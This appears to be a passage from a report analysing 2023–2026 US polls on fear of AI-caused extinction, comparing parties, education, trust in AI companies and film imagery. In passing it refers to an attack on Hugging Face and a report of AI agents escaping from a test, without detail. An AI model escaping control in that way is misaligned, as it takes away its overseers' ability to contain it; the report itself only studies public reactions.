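| At least a significant risk that it does | Politico and Public First, September | 43% (Harris voters) | 34% (Trump voters) | +9 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March | 46% | 37% | +9 |
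| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | +1 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico and Public First, September | 17% (Harris voters) | 17% (Trump voters) | 0 |

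The size of the gap depends partly on how easy a question is to agree with. When nearly everyone agrees, as with the Wisconsin question and AP-NORC's question on human control, the parties have almost no room to differ. The gap also tends to shrink when an answer is so demanding that few people in either party choose it. Differences show up best between these extremes, where a modest shift in opinion changes many people's answers. A pollster could use accurate numbers from the same public to show bipartisan worry, by asking whether AI carries any risk at all, or a partisan divide, by asking whether the risks are very serious.

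The gap also reflects intensity, since many Republicans have some concern about AI but are less likely than Democrats to put it in strong terms. That would explain why the parties were almost level in calling AI somewhat risky in July but 24 points apart in calling its risks very serious in September. It would also fit YouGov's March 2025 poll, in which the parties looked alike except in the share of people who were not concerned at all.

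Offering a middle answer may also shrink the gap on questions about AI in general. Pew and Annenberg both offered one, and more than a third of adults chose it, while nearly everyone in the ABC News poll called AI either good or bad for society. Without the people who chose a middle answer or were not sure, Annenberg's gap grows from 5 points to 11 (73% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans). But Pew's gap shrinks from 7 points to about 3, so the middle answer can't be the whole explanation.

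The gaps in the table from before September are all 9 points or smaller, while some later ones exceed 11. The parties may have moved apart quickly after the summer, or pollsters may have started asking questions that divide them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a question asked the same way before and after September. YouGov did repeat a question, but its earlier figures are from 2023, so the rise among liberals could have happened at any time in the following three years.

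Quinnipiac University found at the end of September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its poll in March. That result is for the whole country, so a rise among Democrats could have cancelled out a fall among Republicans. It is still evidence that the events of the summer did not make everyone more afraid of AI in every respect.

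For extinction alone, a rough estimate can be made by combining YouGov's poll from February and March, the Politico poll (counting people who saw at least a significant risk) and the ABC News poll, with more weight on the more precise results. The average Democratic lead is about 10 points, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. This assumes 650 voters on each side in the Politico poll and 300 people from each party in the ABC News poll. The same method gave a gap of about zero for 2023 to 2025, with a margin of 4 points. The change of about 10 points has a margin of about 6, so it is larger than sampling error can explain.

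The estimate is an average across different questions and a period when the gap may have been growing, so Democrats' lead in October could well have been larger than 10 points. It also measures only the difference between the parties. Around a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction that month, and three in five Democrats did not.

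## Do voters follow their party's leaders on AI risk?

By autumn 2026, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to fear extinction from AI. The three main explanations for this gap lead to different predictions.

- **Elite cues.** Voters may take their opinions from signals given by their party's leaders. Trump dismisses the danger and Sanders stresses it, so their supporters drift apart. If so, the gap should grow after leaders disagree in public, and a leader's keenest supporters should move furthest.
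- **The party in power.** Voters may worry more when the other party governs. If so, the gap should have shifted towards Democrats soon after Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, whatever either president said about AI.
- **Distrust of the companies.** Democrats may have turned against AI companies for allying themselves with Trump, and so believe the worst of their products. If so, they should have lost trust mainly in the companies closest to him, and their fear should have grown with their distrust.

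All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If worry depends on who governs, a Democratic president in 2029 would make Republicans more worried. If it depends on cues from political leaders, the effect would depend on what that president said about AI.

### The gap before the hoax posts

Trump's posts of September 2026 can't have created the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because by early March YouGov had already found a 9-point difference between them on technology ending the human race. In May, 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026).

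This rules out only the narrowest version of the idea that voters take cues from their leaders. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI oversight and Vance had given his Paris speech early in 2025, so Republicans could have learned that their leaders liked AI without hearing anything about extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials already supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair less than Democratic officials did. But Republican voters were keener than Democrats on a pause in 2023, so they were not simply copying their local officials.

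Which party holds the presidency explains general unease about AI well. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in every year of Biden's presidency, and under Trump Democrats became equally concerned and then more so. Control of the presidency explains fear of extinction less well. If it drove that fear, Republicans would have been clearly more afraid than Democrats in 2023, when the parties were about level. The Democratic lead would also have appeared soon after Trump's inauguration, since partisans often change their view of the economy within weeks of a new president taking office. In March 2025, however, YouGov found a gap of only 3 points.

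A month later, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, reported that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Chance could produce a 7-point gap if the poll included about 350 people from each party. Democrats were also more likely to support strict regulation (66% to 54%), but party had no significant effect after adjusting for ideology, race, age and other traits. However, ideology and party overlap so much that adjusting for ideology can hide the effect of party.

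### Who moved, and on what

Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives. Trump's reassurances may still have changed Republicans' minds, because they could have offset a rise in concern. For example, if the attack on Hugging Face would have raised conservatives' concern by 10 points and Trump lowered it by 10, polls would show no change even though conservatives had followed him.

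On policy, Republicans moved much more. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, more Republicans than Democrats supported a six-month pause (63% to 53%). Blaze Media reported that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 44% of Trump's voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 40% wanted it to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris's voters. Among people who had voted for Trump at the previous election, support for a pause fell from 70% to 44%. The earlier question specified six months, while Politico's offered continuing as an alternative. But if the new wording had made a pause less attractive, it would probably have lowered support on both sides, and Democratic support rose slightly.

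Polls about the speed of AI development help date the change. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) covers the second poll in this table, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the party figures for the third.

| AI is developing too fast or too quickly | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
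| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Compared with the average of the two earlier polls, the Republican figure fell by 13 points and the Democratic figure rose by 2. The margin of error on the Republican fall is about 8 points after allowing for weighting, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Trump's hoax posts came between the second and third polls, as we would expect if Republican voters follow their party's leaders. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit people differently, which could explain part of the fall, though it would be odd for a change of pollster to affect only one party.

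Some Republicans unhappy with Trump may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, leaving a more loyal group behind. YouGov found in early June that a record 61% of Americans disapproved of him. But these departures can't explain much of the fall. If 67 of every 100 Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and 10 of those 67 left the party, the share among those who remained would be 57/90, or 63%. To bring it down to 54%, 28 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave in four months, all of them people who thought AI was moving too fast.

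The best evidence that voters follow their party's leaders is on AI policy. Republicans have probably followed their leaders further on policy than on whether AI is dangerous. Their leaders have given reasons to oppose a slowdown, such as competition with China, that a person can accept while still fearing AI.

### Trust in the government and the companies

The best evidence for the distrust explanation is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, but for Anthropic it was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Democrats had less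 reason to see it as Trump's ally.

That is what one would expect if Democrats dislike companies for being close to Trump. But it is only one company, and the ranking included Anthropic for the first time in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether its gap changed. A reputation score also covers much more than safety.

Pew's questions about confidence in the companies and in the government allow a comparison of two of the explanations. The figures below are the shares with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

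| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

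The partisan gap in trust moved by 29 points for the government and 13 for companies, which suggests that the party in power is the larger influence. Having the other party in power also gives Democrats reasonable grounds for greater fear, because the same technology is more dangerous if the people regulating it are incompetent or unwilling. About half of the change on companies came from Republicans becoming more trusting, which Democrats turning against Trump's allies would not explain.

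The parties' reversal on trust in government came fairly early. The Washington Times cited a 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. If distrust of government makes people fear extinction from AI, that fear may have taken longer to develop.

Distrust of AI companies increases fear of AI only if people think the companies are careless, rather than exaggerating how powerful their products are. A Democrat who distrusts Zuckerberg or Huang might discount their reassurances. But Altman signed the extinction statement, so a Democrat who thinks he is dishonest could conclude, as Gebru does, that the warnings serve the companies.

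Distrust of AI companies is also far more common than fear of extinction. In a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Most Republicans therefore distrust the companies on safety but don't see a high risk of extinction.

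Age probably explains very little of the divide, though Axios suggested it might explain part of it because young voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. In the Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm the job opportunities and wages of people like them, about 6 points more than older generations. If Generation Z's share of Democrats were 10 points larger than its share of Republicans, this would account for only 0.6 points (0.10 × 6) of the 8-point party gap on careers and wages.

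### Attaching a party's name to AI policy

The clearest test of whether voters follow their leaders' cues would be to tell a random half of Republicans that Trump calls the danger a hoax, tell the other half nothing, and ask both halves how likely they think extinction is. A parallel experiment could tell Democrats Sanders's view. Few such experiments have been done on AI risk.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment on whether partisans ignore bad news about their own side. The researchers told some participants about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters and others about Republican candidates doing so. They then measured participants' opinions of each party, whether they thought AI regulation should put safety or innovation first, and their support for an immediate ban on developing, training and using powerful AI. The experiment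 can't show whether voters adopt a leader's view of extinction, because participants were told how the parties used AI but not what the parties thought of its dangers, and any effect could come from the deception itself.

The experiment gives a useful figure for Republican opinion. Among 1,477 participants who on average rated Republicans far more favourably than Democrats, 41% supported the ban, which is much more drastic than a pause. Some had just read about deceptive campaigns, which may have raised the figure.

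Two polls from December 2025 hint that Democrats' views on AI regulation depend partly on who they are told supports a policy. In *Preemption polling toplines final* (2025), Demand Progress told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans. 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose the bill, and 14% or 15% said they should support it. A Fabrizio Ward poll for Building America's Future instead asked whether one national standard was better than letting each state set its own. Reyner (2025), in *Fabrizio Poll*, reported that both Harris's and Trump's voters favoured the national standard by double-digit margins.

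Both questions are about replacing state laws, but Democrats answered them in opposite ways. Trump's name may be part of the reason, but so may the rest of the wording. A "standard" sounds like protection, while stopping states from regulating sounds like removing it. Neither pollster asked a version of its question that differed only in whether it named Trump, so nobody can separate the two effects.

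A poll of 750 Republican voters in May 2026 has the same limitation. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, described Trump as considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before its release, and 77% supported the plan. Republicans may have been following Trump towards regulation, or they may have wanted testing anyway. In Politico's poll that spring, about three in four Trump voters wanted the government either to regulate the industry strictly or to set broad principles for it, which suggests that support for testing did not depend on his name.

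Observational studies also have trouble separating cause from effect. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to support moderating AI systems, including for safety and to reduce bias. The study noted that this matches how those parties' leaders talk and suggested that voters take cues from them. The leaders could equally be following their voters, or both could hold values that drew them to the same party.

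### How far Republican voters are from their leaders

Republican leaders mostly reject a slowdown, while their voters are evenly divided. In Politico's September poll, Trump voters split 44% to 40% on a pause, which is effectively a tie because the margin of error on that difference would be at least 7 points with 650 Trump voters. Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points.

The gap between Republican voters and their leaders is wider on regulation in general. Only 13% of Trump voters in Politico's spring poll wanted the government to stay out and leave AI to the market. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reported on a December 2025 poll that made voters choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities across the groups Fox compared.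 So most Republicans preferred caution even when the question included their leaders' main argument against it. But caution is easy to endorse, and voters who chose it may still oppose a pause.

The gap also looks smaller when voters' views are compared with the administration's actions rather than with Trump's posts. The accord of 29 September could satisfy a voter who wants broad principles, but not one who wants strict regulation, because it has no penalties.

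In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A substantial minority of Republicans probably disapprove, though most probably do not. This is a rough estimate that assumes Republicans, counting leaners, make up a third of adults. If 90% of everyone else disapproved, about 20% of Republicans did too. If only 80% of everyone else disapproved, the Republican figure would be about 40%.

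Republicans who identify with MAGA view AI only a little more favourably than other Republicans do. In an April Fox News poll, 57% of MAGA Republicans and 53% of all Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI. If MAGA supporters are half to three-fifths of the party, the figure for other Republicans was 47% to 49%, 8 to 10 points lower. The two groups disagree far more about Trump. YouGov found that 43% of non-MAGA Republicans and 14% of MAGA Republicans said he was using the Justice Department to go after his enemies.

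If Trump's cues strongly shaped opinion on AI, his keenest supporters should stand out more than they do. One reason may be that they hear conflicting cues, since Bannon attacks the companies that Trump praises. Tech Brew (2025) already described a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley boosters. MAGA supporters could also stand out more in doubting that AI could cause extinction, which is a separate question from whether they view AI favourably.

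Polls conflict on whether older or younger adults are more likely to say AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's poll of early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over said so, compared with 64% of adults under 30. In AP-NORC's poll, 60% of people aged 60 and over said so, compared with 70% of those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) supports a rise in worry among the young, but a fall of 19 points among older people in under five months would be remarkable. Older voters are more Republican, so Trump's remarks may have contributed to the fall, but the different polling methods may matter more.

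Education and income also seem to matter. Fox found in April that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favourable one. These figures include voters of all parties, but if the pattern holds among Republicans, the party's working-class voters are further from its leaders on AI than its affluent voters are.

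### Rejected, weakly held or unnoticed

Republican voters who want a pause may have rejected their leaders' view, may disagree without caring much, or may not know that they disagree. A Republican politician thinking of breaking with Trump would face very different consequences in each case.

Few Republicans have rejected their party's approach to AI firmly enough to prefer the Democrats. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans said their own party would handle AI better and 13% said the Democrats would. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, and 22% thought she would have done about the same. Even if every Republican who preferred the Democrats on AI also wanted a pause, they would make up about three in ten of the party's pause supporters (13/44, treating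 Republicans and Trump voters as the same group).

Voters' loyalty in polls depends heavily on the answers offered. When NBC News (2026) let voters reject both parties in March, 33% said neither was good at dealing with AI and 24% said the parties were about the same. Only 20% chose Republicans and 19% Democrats. Nearly everyone picked a side on Fox's question, so it probably measured party loyalty as much as opinions about AI.

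Many voters may also not have noticed that the parties disagree. In late September, after the hoax posts and the announcement of Sanders's ban, AP-NORC asked which party people trusted on AI. It found that 21% chose Republicans, 23% Democrats and 39% neither. The share choosing one of the parties was only 5 points higher than in NBC's earlier poll. These results are weak evidence of ignorance, because people can know what Trump and Sanders think and trust neither. Asking people to state each leader's position would be a better test.

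Trump has also made the disagreement easy to miss, because within two weeks he both called the danger a hoax and signed an agreement to guard against some of it. A Republican who wants stronger controls could reasonably have concluded from the signing that Trump wants them too.

The disagreement is therefore real but mostly weak. Jain found that very few voters of any kind rank AI among their top two issues. Most Republicans who want more caution still trust their party over the Democrats. Trump could probably support stricter rules without upsetting many of them, or oppose such rules without losing many. A Republican challenger would first have to make voters care about AI.

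### What following the same people would settle

Nearly all these comparisons use different people each time. A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would show who changed their mind, and could detect smaller changes. When a share $p$ of a group gives an answer in both of two surveys, the 95% margin of error on the change is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

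where $n$ is the number of people in each survey and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two answers, which is zero if the surveys use separate samples. If 25% of 400 Republicans are worried each time, the margin with separate samples is about 6 points before weighting. With the same 400 people and a correlation of 0.7, it is about 3.3 points.

Annenberg had already interviewed the same people twice before Trump's hoax posts. A third round would show whether the Republicans among them became less supportive of regulation afterwards, and whether support fell most among those who most approved of Trump. If both happened, and Republicans who had not heard his remarks did not change their views, the cue explanation would be much stronger. To test this for views on extinction, researchers would need a panel whose members were asked about it before September.

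A panel would also show how much of the change comes from people leaving the party. YouGov keeps a record of which party its panellists identified with around the 2024 election, and uses it to weight its polls. It could use the same record to check whether people who called themselves Republicans then have changed their views on AI, including those who have since left the party.

Researchers could test the distrust explanation by checking whether Democrats lost confidence in AI companies before they became more afraid of AI. If the fear came first, the explanation would have cause and effect backwards. Even if the distrust came first, that would not prove that it caused the fear, because a news story about OpenAI's agents could reduce trust at once and cause fear more slowly.

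The effect of the party in power is the hardest to test with a new panel, because the last change of president came before Annenberg's first interviews and the next could come in January 2029. To learn whether Republicans become more afraid of AI under a Democrat, researchers would need to start interviewing them well before then.

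## Who hears science fiction or marketing, by education and party

People dismiss warnings about extinction from AI for different reasons. Some think the idea of machines turning on their makers is science fiction. Some suspect the warnings are marketing by AI companies. Others accept that AI could kill everyone but think it too unlikely to worry about. Trump appealed to the first reaction with his marching robots, Jacobin to the second with the phrase "sales pitch", and Speaker Johnson to the third by comparing the warnings with earlier false alarms.

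Each of these people would need different evidence to change their mind. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, should matter much more to someone who thought AI escaping control was science fiction than to someone who suspects the warnings are marketing or thinks extinction is improbable.

Few polls ask about any of these reactions directly, so much of what follows is about what the existing figures can and can't show.

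### Suspicion of marketing

The most direct figure comes from Politico's September 2026 poll, in which 26% of adults thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Landymore (2026), who reported the result in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called these sceptics "a loud minority" but gave no breakdown by party or education. Some of the other 74% may have had no opinion, so they did not all necessarily think the leaders were sincere.

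Thinking the warnings are marketing is also different from thinking they are false. In the same poll, 15% of adults saw a very small risk of AI destroying humanity and 7% saw none, according to Interia's Polish report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* Even if all 22% suspected a marketing stunt, another 4% of adults would have suspected one while seeing at least a moderate risk or choosing no level of risk. That 4% is a minimum, assuming Politico put both questions to its whole sample, and the true figure could be much higher.

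Interia's figures are also the best available on people who think the catastrophe is possible but unlikely. These people outnumbered those who saw no risk by about two to one. Some of the 26% who saw a moderate risk may belong with them, because a person could reasonably call a 5% chance of destroying humanity moderate. Their share could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 41%.

The 7% who saw no risk is not a reliable estimate of how many people think the scenario is science fiction. People can rule out extinction for other reasons, such as a belief that God would not allow it, and someone who finds the scenario far-fetched may still answer "very small" out of caution. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a question for people in Britain, has a similar problem. It offers a choice between a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", and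 a person might choose "unrealistic" because the scenario resembles a film or because they have thought about it and consider it improbable.

People can also reject the warnings because they see AI as an ordinary technology, without finding the warnings fanciful or dishonest. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 49% of adults called AI "just the latest" in a long line of advances that people will learn to use well. Another 49% said it was very different from earlier technologies and threatened to harm humans and society, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Neither answer fit people who thought AI was unprecedented but beneficial, so the even split probably overstates how divided people are.

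An open-ended question doesn't suggest an answer, so someone who brings up a film or a sales pitch in reply gives better evidence of their reaction than someone who ticks a box. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) used open-ended questions to ask Americans what scares and excites them about AI and which companies they trust. But the questions were about AI broadly, and the survey ran from 23 March to 3 April, several months before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September.

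Republicans were more likely than Democrats to dismiss the danger completely in YouGov's March 2025 poll, but YouGov did not ask them why. Distrust of AI companies is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because by 2026 Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in companies to develop AI responsibly. Still, a Republican could trust most AI companies but not Anthropic, as Sacks does.

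### Concern by education

The clearest breakdown by education is about AI in general, not extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence: 72% of Voters Are Concerned* (2025), the polling firm Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked 1,067 likely voters "How concerned are you about AI?" from 30 April to 4 May 2025.

| Group | Voters | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
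|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma | 214 | 33% | 32% | 65% |
| Some college | 269 | 31% | 44% | 75% |
| College degree | 395 | 31% | 45% | 76% |
| Graduate degree | 155 | 32% | 42% | 74% |
| Democrats | 373 | 34% | 40% | 74% |
| Republicans | 352 | 28% | 42% | 70% |

Voters whose education ended with high school were about 10 points less likely to be concerned than those who had been to college. The margin of error on that gap is about 7 points before allowing for weighting, so the gap is probably real. The 4-point gap between the parties is within its margin of error.

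Voters who had gone to college were more likely to be concerned about AI, but the whole difference came from people who were somewhat concerned. About a third of voters at every level of education were very concerned.

Party explains almost none of this education gap. Trump's voters were nearly as likely to be concerned as Harris's (72% to 74%). In the high-school group, 59% had voted for Trump, compared with about 44% of the voters with more education, but that 15-point difference would account for only 0.3 points of the gap (0.15 × 2).

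Strong concern was more closely related to income. About 34% of voters from households earning less than $100,000 a year were very concerned, compared with 23% of those from richer households. That 11-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 6 points before weighting. Richer voters may have more to gain from AI, for example through their investments, or may feel less threatened by its effect on jobs. Both explanations concern AI's economic effects rather than catastrophe.

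The education pattern also changes with the question. When Rasmussen and Heartland asked whether AI would be used more to empower individuals or to control them, 48% of voters with some college but no degree expected control, compared with 35% of those with a graduate degree. College graduates are more likely than other Americans to call AI a benefit to themselves, according to Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026), which draws on four polls between August 2023 and January 2026. Over that period, the share who called AI a risk grew among both graduates and non-graduates.

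These results are compatible, because a graduate can use AI every day, benefit from it, and still be somewhat concerned about where it is heading. But they don't clearly show that either education group takes the dangers more seriously, and none of them measures belief that AI could cause extinction.

### Education within each party

Education could have opposite effects in the two parties. Graduates tend to follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know what their party's leaders think. If voters follow their leaders, Democratic graduates should be more worried than other Democrats, and Republican graduates less worried than other Republicans.

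If education is linked to more concern in one party and less in the other, a breakdown by education alone could hide this completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of Democratic graduates and 70% of other Democrats are concerned, compared with 70% of Republican graduates and 80% of other Republicans. If the parties are the same size and have equal shares of graduates, 75% of graduates and 75% of non-graduates are concerned, and education seems to make no difference.

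Rasmussen and Heartland published results by education and by party but did not split each party by education. Their sample was too small for that split to help much. If half of their 352 Republicans were graduates, the margin of error on the gap between the two halves would be about 10 points before weighting, as large as the education gap in the whole sample. Politico's poll had about twice as many people. Blaze Media asked for that poll's demographic breakdown but had not received a response by its deadline.

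Even a larger survey from spring 2025 would be a poor guide to opinion in autumn 2026. Trump had not yet called the danger a hoax and Sanders had not yet proposed his ban, so educated voters had fewer cues from politicians to follow.

### Knowing about AI

Education is a poor measure of how much someone knows about AI, since a lawyer may never have used a chatbot and a programmer may have left college after a year. Polls with questions about people's knowledge or experience of AI give mixed results.

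Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in a late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. How reliable this gap is depends on how many people said they knew a great deal. If a tenth of the 1,110 respondents did, the share concerned was about 14 points higher among them than among everyone else, with a margin of error of about 13 points after allowing for weighting. If only a twentieth did, the gap could easily be due to chance.

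People who say they know a great deal about AI may also overestimate what they know. Some will have read a lot of alarming news, which would make them more confident and more concerned without teaching them much about how AI works.

People who have worked in the technology industry are about as likely as adults overall to be concerned that some technology will end the human race. In YouGov's survey of February and March 2026, 43% of them were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults. Both shares were higher among technology workers because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 46% of technology workers and 48% of all adults were concerned. The group includes anyone who ever had a job in the industry, so many of them may never have worked on AI.

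*What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. describes a study of 403 Americans for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. In October 2025 participants rated 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The researchers averaged each person's ratings and tested which traits predicted the average. Education, self-rated knowledge of AI and political views did not, and all the traits tested together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

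That study is weak evidence about extinction because it averages worry about extinction with worry about scams, job losses and misinformation. With 403 participants, it could also have missed correlations below roughly 0.1. Only 1 participant claimed to have no knowledge of AI and only 10 called themselves experts, so the study is little help in judging what experts believe. Still, if education or knowledge strongly affected general worry about AI, the study would probably have detected it.

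Comparisons over time also can't show whether learning about AI makes people more negative about it. Gallup (2026) found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had both increased in every age group. Learning about AI may have made people more negative, but news such as layoffs could also have done so, while familiarity grew for other reasons. A panel survey could help distinguish these explanations.

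A short factual quiz would measure knowledge better. It could ask whether engineers write a model's behaviour line by line or train the model on examples. Someone who knows the answer can more easily understand why an AI system's makers might not be able to control it, but may still think the danger is small.

### The Terminator

Films could make the warnings more or less credible. Someone who has watched machines exterminate people in a film can easily picture what the scientists describe, and people tend to think vivid events are more likely. But that viewer has also learned to think of the scenario as entertainment, which makes it easier to laugh at.

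*Artificial Intelligence*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that science fiction has increased fear of AI by leading many people to associate it with deadly machines like those in *The Terminator*. The magazine also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, whose explanation doesn't depend on films. He thinks people become much more scared of any technology that threatens to change society fundamentally, such as genetic engineering or nuclear energy.

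Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* himself when the Associated Press interviewed him for its story on the AP-NORC poll. "People relate to that," he said of the film, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He added that he didn't know where AI would end up, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, the Los Angeles Times reported. His remarks show that someone can recognise the film in the warnings without dismissing them, but one interview can't show how common that is.

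Most Americans accept one premise of such films, that machines can become more intelligent than people. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 19% said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, 46% said this was likely to happen eventually, and 23% thought it unlikely. The first two groups made up 65% of adults, but only 41% were concerned about a technology ending humanity. At least 24% of adults (65 − 41) therefore accepted the premise without having that concern. Their doubts must be about what intelligent machines would do or whether people could stop them.

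Technology workers were somewhat more likely than the public to accept the premise of superhuman machines, at 74% (20% already and 54% eventually), but they were hardly more likely to be concerned.

Two other results make it unlikely that films are the main source of the fear. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, more were worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger in *The Terminator*. Concern also fell by more than half among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2025, while their familiarity with the films probably changed little. Films could still affect how people interpret new events, such as a report of AI agents escaping from a test.

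In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI causing extinction made that outcome seem more credible, which is indirect evidence that people don't simply laugh at the scenario. But the headlines imitated a serious newspaper, which may have weakened the association with films.

Clearer Thinking's participants also took "slaughterbots" seriously, even though weapons that find and kill people without human oversight resemble something from a film. These came sixth of the 16 concerns, with an average rating above "somewhat concerned". The description mentioned drones in Ukraine, and a danger that resembles a film can apparently still worry people if they know that something similar has already happened. Participants were least concerned about AI systems suffering, which Travis M. suggested many people consider impossible or morally unimportant.

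To test the effect of film imagery properly, researchers could show everyone the same warning and add a still from *The Terminator* for a random half. They would need to measure credibility and concern separately, since the picture might make people more anxious while making the event seem less likely. They would also need enough Republicans and Democrats to compare the effect in each party. If the picture made Republicans take the warning less seriously, advocates who illustrate their articles with red-eyed robots would be reinforcing Trump's argument.

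### Distrusting AI leaders and believing the warnings

Most people who distrust AI executives do not reject those executives' warnings about extinction, according to Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll. It found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all), and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

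These groups must overlap considerably. The 27% who weren't concerned, or gave no answer, could all have distrusted the leaders. Even then, the share of adults who distrusted the leaders and were also concerned would be

$$74 - 27 = 47$$

per cent. The overlap can't be larger than 73%, because that is everyone who was concerned. So between 47% and 73% of adults held both views, and at least 64% of those who distrusted the leaders were concerned (47/74).

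The same arithmetic doesn't show whether people who distrust the leaders are more or less concerned than people who trust them. If distrust and concern were unrelated, about 54% of adults would hold both views (0.74 × 0.73). A larger overlap would mean that distrustful people were more concerned, and a smaller one that they were less concerned. The range includes all three possibilities, so only a breakdown of concern by trust could settle the question.

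The overlap is also less certain among people with the strongest views. Only 38% were very concerned about human survival, and 45% had no trust at all in the leaders. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so nobody may have held both views. But at least 18% of adults had no trust at all and were at least somewhat concerned (45 − 27).

Distrust of AI leaders is far more common than the belief that their warnings are marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% distrust the leaders, while Politico found that 26% consider the warnings marketing. If both polls describe the same public, at least 48% of adults distrust the leaders but didn't call their warnings marketing. Many of them presumably think the executives are careless or greedy, which gives them more reason to fear what the companies are building.

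Reuters/Ipsos came close to asking about that combination in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Anyone with this worry must believe both that AI could do serious harm and that the companies are failing to prevent it. But "serious harm" could mean unemployment, so the poll doesn't show that these people believed AI could cause extinction.

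In the same poll, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Since 73% thought the companies were doing too little, at least 42% (73 + 69 − 100) had followed that news and still held this view.

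## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but most are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The leaders' warnings might persuade more people if someone else delivered them. Researchers call it a messenger effect when a message's persuasiveness depends on who delivers it.

### Expertise, interest and party

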